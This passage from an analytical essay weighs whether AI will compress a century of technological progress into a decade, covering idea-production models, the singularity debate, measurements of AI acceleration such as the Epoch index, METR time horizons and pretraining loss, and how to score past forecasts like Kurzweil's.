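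In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches 80%. Nordhaus found the share rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, which would bring it to 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 47% for everything else. At Nordhaus's rate, that 47% would reach 80% in about 2096, so the economy is roughly on the schedule he projected from the older data. He warns that nobody fully understands why capital's share has risen, and that housing and measurement errors may account for part of the rise.

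His tests don't account for machines that do research, though. The simulation keeps the rate of innovation fixed while cheap capital slowly takes over. Machines that did research would raise that rate, and growth could then take off long before capital's share approached 80%. The century of warning therefore applies only if growth accelerates through the gradual spread of cheap capital.

### More research for each advance

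The main reason to doubt that innovation will speed up is that each advance has been taking more work. According to Forethought's summary of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold since 1930, while the rate of technological progress has stayed roughly constant.

Thorstad collects cases of declining research productivity in single industries. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 by spending vastly more on research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

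Alexey Guzey and co-authors object that Bloom's team expected exponential growth from series that may never have been exponential. The decline is smaller when measured against linear growth, but it doesn't disappear. If twenty times as many researchers together add the same amount to productivity each year, each of them adds a twentieth as much as before. Jones and colleagues accept that their additive model doesn't explain this.

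In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet tried to explain with a toy model why science advances in a straight line. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each devotes a career's worth of effort to the best discoveries still available. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher collects 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially, and that science keeps advancing steadily only because the number of scientists has grown exponentially. His figures fit an exponential decline loosely at best, since if impact fell by a constant factor, the third researcher would collect about 120 points, not 246.

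Chollet then applies the same model of a field to an AI that studies AI and rewrites itself after each discovery. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but the next one is worth less, and in the long run its progress shrinks towards zero. The assumptions guarantee this result because the total value of all discoveries is finite, however fast the AI works. Chollet acknowledges that he chose random distributions because he had no data. He also accepts that progress could be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remain, and that an AI whose resources grew fast enough could sustain linear progress or better. People now disagree about how fast those resources will grow.

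Thorstad argues more carefully against the singularity hypothesis. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good grounds for thinking they will then improve themselves until they exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it. Ideas get harder to find, for machines as well as people, because the easy ones are found first. The slowest part of a process limits its speed. Chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build. Exponential growth in computing power has produced linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He adds that equating intelligence with hardware would imply that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

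By contrast, the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. His example is Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Nick Bostrom had argued that improving an AI could stay easy for a long time, for instance because its owners could train it on much larger libraries. Thorstad accepts that such gains could come quickly, but sees no reason for them to continue through many rounds of improvement.

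MacAskill and Moorhouse reply in their Forethought paper that there is still a great deal of room for improvement. They roughly estimate that AI models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does, and the brain is probably far from the best possible design. Much of Thorstad's argument is also irrelevant to an institution that wants good advice, because a decision-support system can provide it by matching human experts, without being a thousand times more intelligent than they are. Thorstad concedes that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge.

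### A model both sides can use

Economists describe all this with a short equation, up to a constant:

dA/dt = S^λ · A^φ

Here A is existing knowledge, S is research effort, and dA/dt is the new knowledge produced each year.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. People who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so λ is probably below 1. At 0.75, the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, doubling the number of researchers yields 68% more ideas, and a hundredfold increase yields about 32 times as many.

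The exponent φ (phi), which earlier turned Kurzweil's double exponential into an ordinary one, measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is 1, doubling knowledge doubles the ideas that a given effort produces. If φ is 0, existing knowledge makes no difference, and if φ is negative, it makes new ideas harder to find. With λ at 0.75, Bloom's estimates for the American economy imply a φ of −1.4, so each doubling of knowledge cuts the ideas that a given effort produces to about 38% of what they were.

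If research effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of knowledge settles at λn/(1 − φ). With effort growing 4% a year, this is 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. In this model, progress has been steady because the research workforce kept expanding, and it would slow if the workforce stopped growing.

The calculation changes if knowledge produces research effort, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose that doubling knowledge about AI software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. S then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(λ+φ). The table shows how percentage growth depends on λ+φ.

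| Who does the research | Accelerates | Holds steady | Fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | φ above 1 | φ = 1 | φ below 1 |
| AI that multiplies in proportion to knowledge | λ + φ above 1 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ below 1 |

The condition in the second row means that a loop sustains itself only if doubling the total research input at least doubles the quality of the output. Most inventions fall far short. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 copier of 1959, which saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox who were designing the next copier. This created a feedback loop, but it died out almost immediately.

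For the economy as a whole, λ + φ is 0.75 − 1.4, or −0.65, so a loop that relied on knowledge alone would fade quickly. Software may be different, as MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates suggesting that doubling the research more than doubles performance in several areas of software. They give a roughly even chance that AI would speed up its own software progress in this way.

### A century of progress in a decade

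Their larger claim does not need a self-sustaining loop. It needs only a very large increase in research effort, whatever the source. They define a century of progress as what would happen if effort kept growing 4% a year for 100 years, which would raise TFP about three and a half times. (A century of Philippon's constant additions, starting from today's level, would not even double it.)

Fitting a century of progress into ten years takes more than ten times as many researchers, because researchers duplicate one another's work and would reach the harder ideas of 2080 within a few years. The estimate in the Forethought paper has two steps. First, an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort makes progress ten times faster if λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work, is 0.75. Effort then grows by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, to keep progress at that speed. That growth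 multiplies effort by another 28.9 over a decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

The sudden jump at the start flatters the result, since it brings in a crowd of researchers on the first day. If effort instead rises by the same percentage throughout, the growth rate g has to satisfy

(n/g) · (e^(10λg) − 1) = e^(100λn) − 1

where n is the normal 4% and e^(10g) is the total increase over the decade. φ has dropped out. Harder ideas slow the ordinary century and the compressed one alike, so the sum comes out the same however fast ideas get harder, provided that φ is below 1 and the economy starts from steady growth. The answer depends heavily on λ.

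| λ | Effort needed by the decade's end | Same, if only thinking increases | Progress from a ten-million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 times | 17,000 times | 310 years |
| 0.75 | 2,700 times | 81,000 times | 280 years |
| 0.5 | 27,000 times | 2.1 million times | 220 years |

(The normal growth rate matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse round 4% from Bloom's average of 4.3% a year for 1930 to 2015, but a twentyfold rise over 90 years is only 3.4% a year. At that rate, the figure for λ = 1 drops to about 500.)

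So 600 looks too low, by a factor of four or five at their λ. Their conclusion still holds because research effort grows by far more than that in their cautious case. This case begins when AI contributes as much research as all human researchers, and it assumes that developers can no longer enlarge their training runs and that no software feedback loop starts. Better algorithms still multiply the effort by 10,000 over the decade and additional chips multiply it by 1,000, for a total of ten million, or a fivefold increase every year. They say this would bring over 300 years of progress. The formula gives about 280 years at their λ, and more than 200 even when λ is 0.5.

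The calculation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so sceptics can't use that trend as an objection to it. Its weak point is the assumption that AI effort can replace S, which in the historical data represents people with laboratories.

### Experiments, equipment and physical labour

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that research involves more than thinking, since scientists also have to wait for drug trials, build pilot plants and handle samples. In one version of their model, thinking makes up 70% of research effort, in line with labour's share of American research spending, and physical labour and equipment make up the rest. The third column of the table applies this split and assumes that the physical part does not grow. This makes the required increase in thinking much larger, but a ten-million-fold increase would still be enough.

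That version assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between thinking and physical inputs, so enough thought can always make up for a missing laboratory. The conclusion fails if the elasticity is lower. At 0.5, with the same 70:30 split, even unlimited thinking could raise total research effort only 3.3 times until somebody built more laboratories, and the decade would bring at most about 21 years of progress. Nordhaus identified the same condition for the whole economy.

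Thorstad's bottlenecks lead to a similar limit. If nine-tenths of the time a process takes could be cut to zero and the last tenth could not be shortened at all, the process would run ten times faster. That is exactly the speedup needed to fit a century of research into a decade, so the claim fails if more than a tenth of research time cannot be shortened.

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's three replies is that progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if medicine didn't advance at all. This reply works if progress means new knowledge. It works less well if progress means productivity, as it does in their own calculation, because the products of fast-improving fields also get cheaper, and people may then spend a smaller share of their income on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede this in a footnote,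 and Nordhaus found this pattern across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929.

They also expect abundant AI thinking to make each experiment more productive. AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most useful experiments. People and later robots would build more laboratories because the returns would be so high. They seem right about the direction of these effects, but nobody has measured their size, and new laboratories and robots take time to build. Their last reply is that AI researchers would have advantages people lack, such as mastering many fields at once or working on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

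To be safe, they raise the required effort tenfold, to 10,000 times, and still find a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. They are less confident in another footnote, which assumes that researchers do the easily divided work first, so extra effort helps less and less. In that case, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises TFP growth only to about 20% a year, not far above the 15% that would be ten times normal. They acknowledge that the outcome is unclear if ideas also get harder to find.

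### Disputes about the past and about replacing researchers

Several of these disagreements concern the past, and better data could settle them. Economists still argue over whether TFP grows by constant amounts or constant percentages, whether it is a fair measure of innovation, how much researchers hinder one another, and whether the faster growth since 2019 will last. The two sides hardly differ on the main historical question. Neither Thorstad nor MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that growth in the wider economy has been speeding up, and both sides accept that ideas get harder to find.

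The disagreement is over whether AI can replace researchers, and the record of human research cannot settle it. Nordhaus illustrates why with airline pilots. Going from two pilots to one doubles the productivity of pilots, but going from one to none means pilots no longer limit output. All the productivity statistics come from economies that still needed human researchers. Evidence on how well AI can carry out whole research projects, and on how much those projects depend on physical work, would therefore be more useful for predicting the next decade than another fifty years of total factor productivity data.

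Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found them divided over whether AI that did nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely to be right as wrong. Respondents gave explosive progress a 20% chance within two years of human-level AI and an 80% chance within thirty, and these answers had barely changed since 2016.

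Better advice for governments depends mainly on advances in software and chips, which are only part of science and the economy. Research in these fields needs few drug trials or pilot plants, and a feedback loop is most plausible there. A ministry could get far better advice within a decade even if national productivity still grew by only 1% or 2% a year.

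## Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up

National productivity figures combine the effects of AI with those of everything else in the economy, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster. Researchers therefore test the models directly. They choose an indicator, fit a constant trend to its early values, and look for a date after which the values depart from that trend. Then they wait to see whether later models also depart from it.

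In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether four indicators of AI capability had accelerated. It fitted eight curves to each indicator, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can always match past data, so Epoch compared how well the curves predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It also reran the test using a value of each indicator for every day, because a developer that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster.

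On three of the four indicators, a pair of straight lines predicted progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the data show an acceleration but not its exact form. Progress did not speed up on the fourth indicator, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But this indicator had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect.

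### How the scale can create or hide a break

Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every year, and its chance of answering a question correctly follows the S-curve that exam designers usually assume. Its yearly scores on a single test might then be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, with gains of 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. An observer could see acceleration in the first three years or a slowdown in the last three, although ability rose steadily throughout.

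Task lengths raise the same problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the longest programming tasks that successive models could finish, measured by how long a human programmer needs: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In hours, almost all the progress came in the last two steps. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the first step was the largest. But that step took 21 months, while the next two took 8 and 6, so the pace rose from about 1.9 doublings a year to 3.3 and then 4. These figures show acceleration on both scales, but far less on the logarithmic one.

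Smoothly rescaling an indicator can straighten a gradual curve, but it can't remove a sharp corner. If an indicator y suddenly starts rising twice as fast, the rescaled indicator f(y) changes at the rate f′(y)·dy/dt. Since f′(y) is the same just before and just after the corner, the rescaled rate also doubles there. A sharp corner is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a gradual curve, although the two can look alike with a dozen noisy data points.

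### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Such indices borrow a model from exam statistics, in which the chance that AI model i succeeds on item j is

σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-curve described above. Estimating all of these together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has no natural meaning.

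Epoch AI estimates that the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Later data confirmed this change in pace. A straight line through the thirteen record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, passes within 2.2 points of each. Progress on the index was therefore faster than before, but it did not accelerate again in that period.

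At a pace of 14 points a year, a five-point gain on the index takes 5/14 of a year, or a little over four months. If a gain of that size took only two months, the pace has roughly doubled.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was five points lower. Testers were already using GPT-6 Astra in September, so the gain took roughly two months.

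The pace between consecutive records is a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up. It has ranged from under 2 points a year to about 55, because releases are irregular and each score is uncertain by two or three points either way. Distance from the trend line is a steadier measure. Extending the line to 9 November, when Fable 5.2 was released, gives about 168, so the new record is six points, or about five months, ahead of the trend. No earlier record was nearly as far from the line. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 a week later, which makes a fluke in one model less likely. Something probably changed in autumn 2026, but confirming a break in the trend will require later data.

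### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have already been timed on. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with a 12-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The 12 hours is the person's working time, not the model's, and a horizon of that length does not imply that the model's results are reliable.

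METR's time horizon for AI has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimates covering a longer period put the doubling time at about seven months, so the trend has steepened even on a logarithmic scale.

The newest points on such a chart are the least certain. Lee reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few remained that could show its limit. GPT-5's estimate six months earlier was three hours, so the low end implies a doubling every eight months and the high end one every six weeks. A planner who looked only at the central estimate of 12 hours would have seen a dramatic acceleration that the data could neither confirm nor rule out.

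METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

The two indicators agree well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, task length doubles every 4.3 months, or grows about sevenfold a year, so linear growth in the index means exponential growth in task length. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which developers train their models to do.

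### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

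Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The choice of scale is unlikely to explain so sharp a break. Nobody can predict code perfectly, so loss has a floor above zero, but allowing for the floor makes the break sharper. With a floor of 0.5, for example, the gap between loss and the floor shrank by about 5% a year before the break and by nearly 50% a year after it.

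A measurement error could still explain the apparent break in the trend in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and the graph may not correct for that. But a change in 2024 could more easily distort the early part of the trend than create a break in 2026.

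A more serious problem is that loss can stay flat while a model's abilities improve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
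| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points, or about a year and a half of the ECI trend. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The difference comes from later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the developer rewards correct answers. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly improved between 2023 and late 2025, while growth in the capability indices sped up.

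In 2026, conversely, loss fell much faster while the capability indices stayed close to their trends for most of the year. In a note of 5 December, METR's researchers still described the ECI and their own capability index as not breaking trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their hypothesis that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better results. Fable 5.2's score makes "not breaking trend" debatable, but even on the most generous reading of the ECI, the pace doubled rather than rising sevenfold.

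The fall in loss may also be a delayed catch-up. gw (2026) argues in a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the results of two years of research then appeared together in a model finished around March 2026. The figures are compatible with this. At the fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.04 in the two years before the break and by 0.12 in the nine months after it. Over the whole period, that averages about 0.06 a year, slower than the drop of 0.08 in roughly a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

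### AI doing AI research

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would be a stronger reason to expect acceleration to last. In the previous section's idea-production model, AI would have to add enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. OpenAI and METR have measured parts of this loop.

Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, went from completing an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours to completing 46%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also reports a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These gains are large, but measurements from two dates can't show acceleration, and scores in the middle of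 an S-curve rise quickly even when ability grows steadily. Being able to do half the tasks also doesn't double the speed of research, since people still have to do the other half and find out which results are wrong.

In an earlier test, METR compared the cost of research by people and by AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of paid time, much of it spent on ideas that fail. The Decoder reports that six AI models started from a record set in March 2026 with budgets of up to $10,000 each, and the best gained 1% to 1.5%. Paying people for the same improvement would have cost roughly $2,500 to $3,750.

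OpenAI's figures and the speedrun each cover only part of research. To measure the combined effect, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. Scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace by about 70%.

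The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

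Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Epoch's public scores partly support this. From November 2025 to June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose at about 23 points a year, while the best score from any developer rose at about 17 points a year.

Fist, Khan and colleagues reviewed the evidence available by August 2026 in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They found real support for the claim that companies are moving quickly towards automated AI research. Models' software skills were improving exponentially, and in one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. The evidence on whether models could choose good research directions was less clear.

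They considered it unknown how much all this would speed up AI progress in general. Anthropic's index had moved to a steeper trend by August, but Epoch's had not. Full automation might only maintain the current pace if computing power runs short or each further gain takes more research. It was also unclear how far progress on problems with checkable answers would carry over to those without them. The METR assessment and Fable 5.2's record have since strengthened the case for acceleration, but neither shows how far such progress carries over.

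### One-time jump or lasting acceleration

A new technique or a bigger training run can raise scores once without changing the pace of later progress. Just after the jump, the chart looks the same as it would if progress had permanently sped up.

In Anthropic's data, a one-time jump in capability is hard to distinguish from a faster rate of progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the company's public models alone fit a single step up when it introduced its larger Mythos models. The unreleased models that METR saw count against that reading, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. But dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits them well. A jump and an acceleration could both have occurred, since a better model may arrive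 as a jump and then help its developers work faster.

New models will separate the possibilities fairly soon. The table extends the ECI from Fable 5.2's 174 under three assumptions.

| What happened in autumn 2026 | Later pace | Best score, May 2027 | Best score, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting acceleration | 28 points a year | 188 | 202 |
| One-time jump | 14 points a year | 181 | 188 |
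| Temporary lead, then back to the old line | 14 points a year on average | 175 | 182 |

With an error of about three points either way, six months may be enough to distinguish the first from the last, and a year should be enough to distinguish it from both others. The loss data can be used for a similar test. OpenAI expects further major capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the 2026 rate, but about a year at the catch-up rate of 0.06 per year.

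A steep rise in AI progress would not prove a feedback loop, because companies could produce that rise by spending more each year. Evidence for a loop would be faster progress with the same computing power and staff, together with AI making discoveries that its developers use. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but had little confidence in that conclusion. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look more exceptional than it is.

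### From benchmark scores to advice

The acceleration is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can therefore run reinforcement learning on millions of problems without asking a person to grade them. A ministry deciding whether to reform pensions has no such check, because the results may take decades to appear, and even then it won't know what a different reform would have done.

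METR's November update included some tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even in programming, roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers, according to METR's *Notes*.

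Naam finds a larger gap in daily use. At an 80% success rate, AI can complete real research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates based on the indices are several hours. Part of the difference comes from how people define and time the tasks, since an expert who knows a project can finish in minutes what takes a newcomer hours. But a minister's adviser also needs to know the background, work out what the question really is and notice when it changes.

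Better models should improve the parts of advice that can be checked, such as finding evidence, analysing data and testing the arithmetic in a budget. If a ministry's advice is now limited by those tasks, faster progress on the benchmarks will soon improve it. But if the limit is judgment about people, politics and untested policies, the ECI could grow twice as fast without the advice improving any faster than before.

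## Scoring past forecasts of fast progress

Premise 2 of the argument is that advanced decision-support systems will arrive soon. Benchmarks measure what models can do now and can't supply a date, so decision-makers have to rely partly on forecasters, whose earlier forecasts they can at least check. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is a good first case because it made hundreds of predictions for specific years. The dates he predicted were mostly too early, whereas people forecasting AI progress over the past few years have mostly predicted dates that were too late.

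### How to score a forecaster

Because futurists write in prose, a scorer first splits the text into separate dated claims and then decides what will count as true. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a 2013 project on LessWrong, told its judges to accept a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. The judges had to decide what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a word like "routinely", and to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt.

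The judges should be independent of the forecaster. They should also take the claims in random order, or they will pick the interesting ones. Their verdicts mean little without a simple forecast for comparison, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". The scorer should also note whether each miss was early or late, since forecasts that are consistently ten years too early are still useful if readers correct for the error.

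The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, questioned 169 people, some of them experts in the subject and others "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

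| Forecaster | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experts beat the superforecasters, and both did far worse than a person who knew nothing and said so. But one event is weak evidence. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

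(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by giving their honest probability. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can avoid and which takes many events to average out.

Vague statements can't be scored with this formula. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre as saying that humanity has about a year or two left to decide whether to replace itself with machines. A judge in 2027 couldn't determine whether that had come true.

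A subtler problem is that easy and hard predictions count equally. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One judge marked the first claim false and the second true, so the forecast scores 50% even though its only bold claim was wrong. Scores also depend on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count half, and 67% if they count in full.

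### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The LessWrong project split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered to judge them and nine did, making 531 assessments on a five-point scale. One judge assessed all 172 statements and another only ten. Because Kurzweil seemed to have forced many predictions into a ten-year format, the organiser counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

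In 2020 a new panel of 34 volunteers judged 105 of the book's statements about 2019. They made 3,078 assessments, and 24 of the volunteers judged all 105 statements.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | just over 50% |

The judges found about 43% of the predictions for 2009 at least weakly true, compared with about 24% of those for 2019. Part of the drop may be because only the predictions for 2009 had two extra years to come true.

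A separate group of volunteers, on the site Youtopia, judged the predictions about 2009 more harshly. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that they rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Their result is less reliable because they could choose which predictions to judge.

Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%), and later 127 of 147 (86%). Some of the gap between his scores and the volunteers' may come from how they divided the text into claims. If three claims depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, the volunteers record four misses where Kurzweil might record one. But this can hardly explain a difference of more than 40 points. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, infer that Kurzweil makes poor use of feedback, and advise paying more attention to his model of exponential trends than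 to his personal judgment.

Among the predictions for 2019, the judges gave their best rating to the one that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second-best, which was much less obvious in 1999, was that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major political issue because databases would record practically every move a person made.

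The judges agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes. Another was that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The other three also concerned lifelike contact with people who are not in the room, so at least five of the misses came from overestimating a single technology.

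Armstrong and his co-authors call the 43% score impressive because many of the claims were specific. One was that spare computing power on the Internet would be combined into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Yet calling every statement false would have scored slightly higher for 2009, at 46%, and far higher for 2019, at about 65%. Nobody would have learned what to expect from that strategy, so a raw percentage is a poor measure of usefulness. A fairer comparison would be with someone else who wrote down specific predictions at about the same time. One commenter proposed Joseph McMoneagle, a self-described psychic whose 1998 book predicted that the average computer of 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory and that there would be a cure for most cancers by the same year.

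The Brier score doesn't help here either. If we treat each of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as a claim of certainty and leave out the undecided verdicts, he scores about 0.52, which is twice as bad as saying 50% every time. But he never said he was certain of each one.

The judges were also volunteers from LessWrong and a futurology forum, and they may have been wrong about which technologies existed. They disagreed a good deal about some simple statements, such as the claim that a student's lack of a computer was rarely an issue by 2019.

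### Too early, or wrong?

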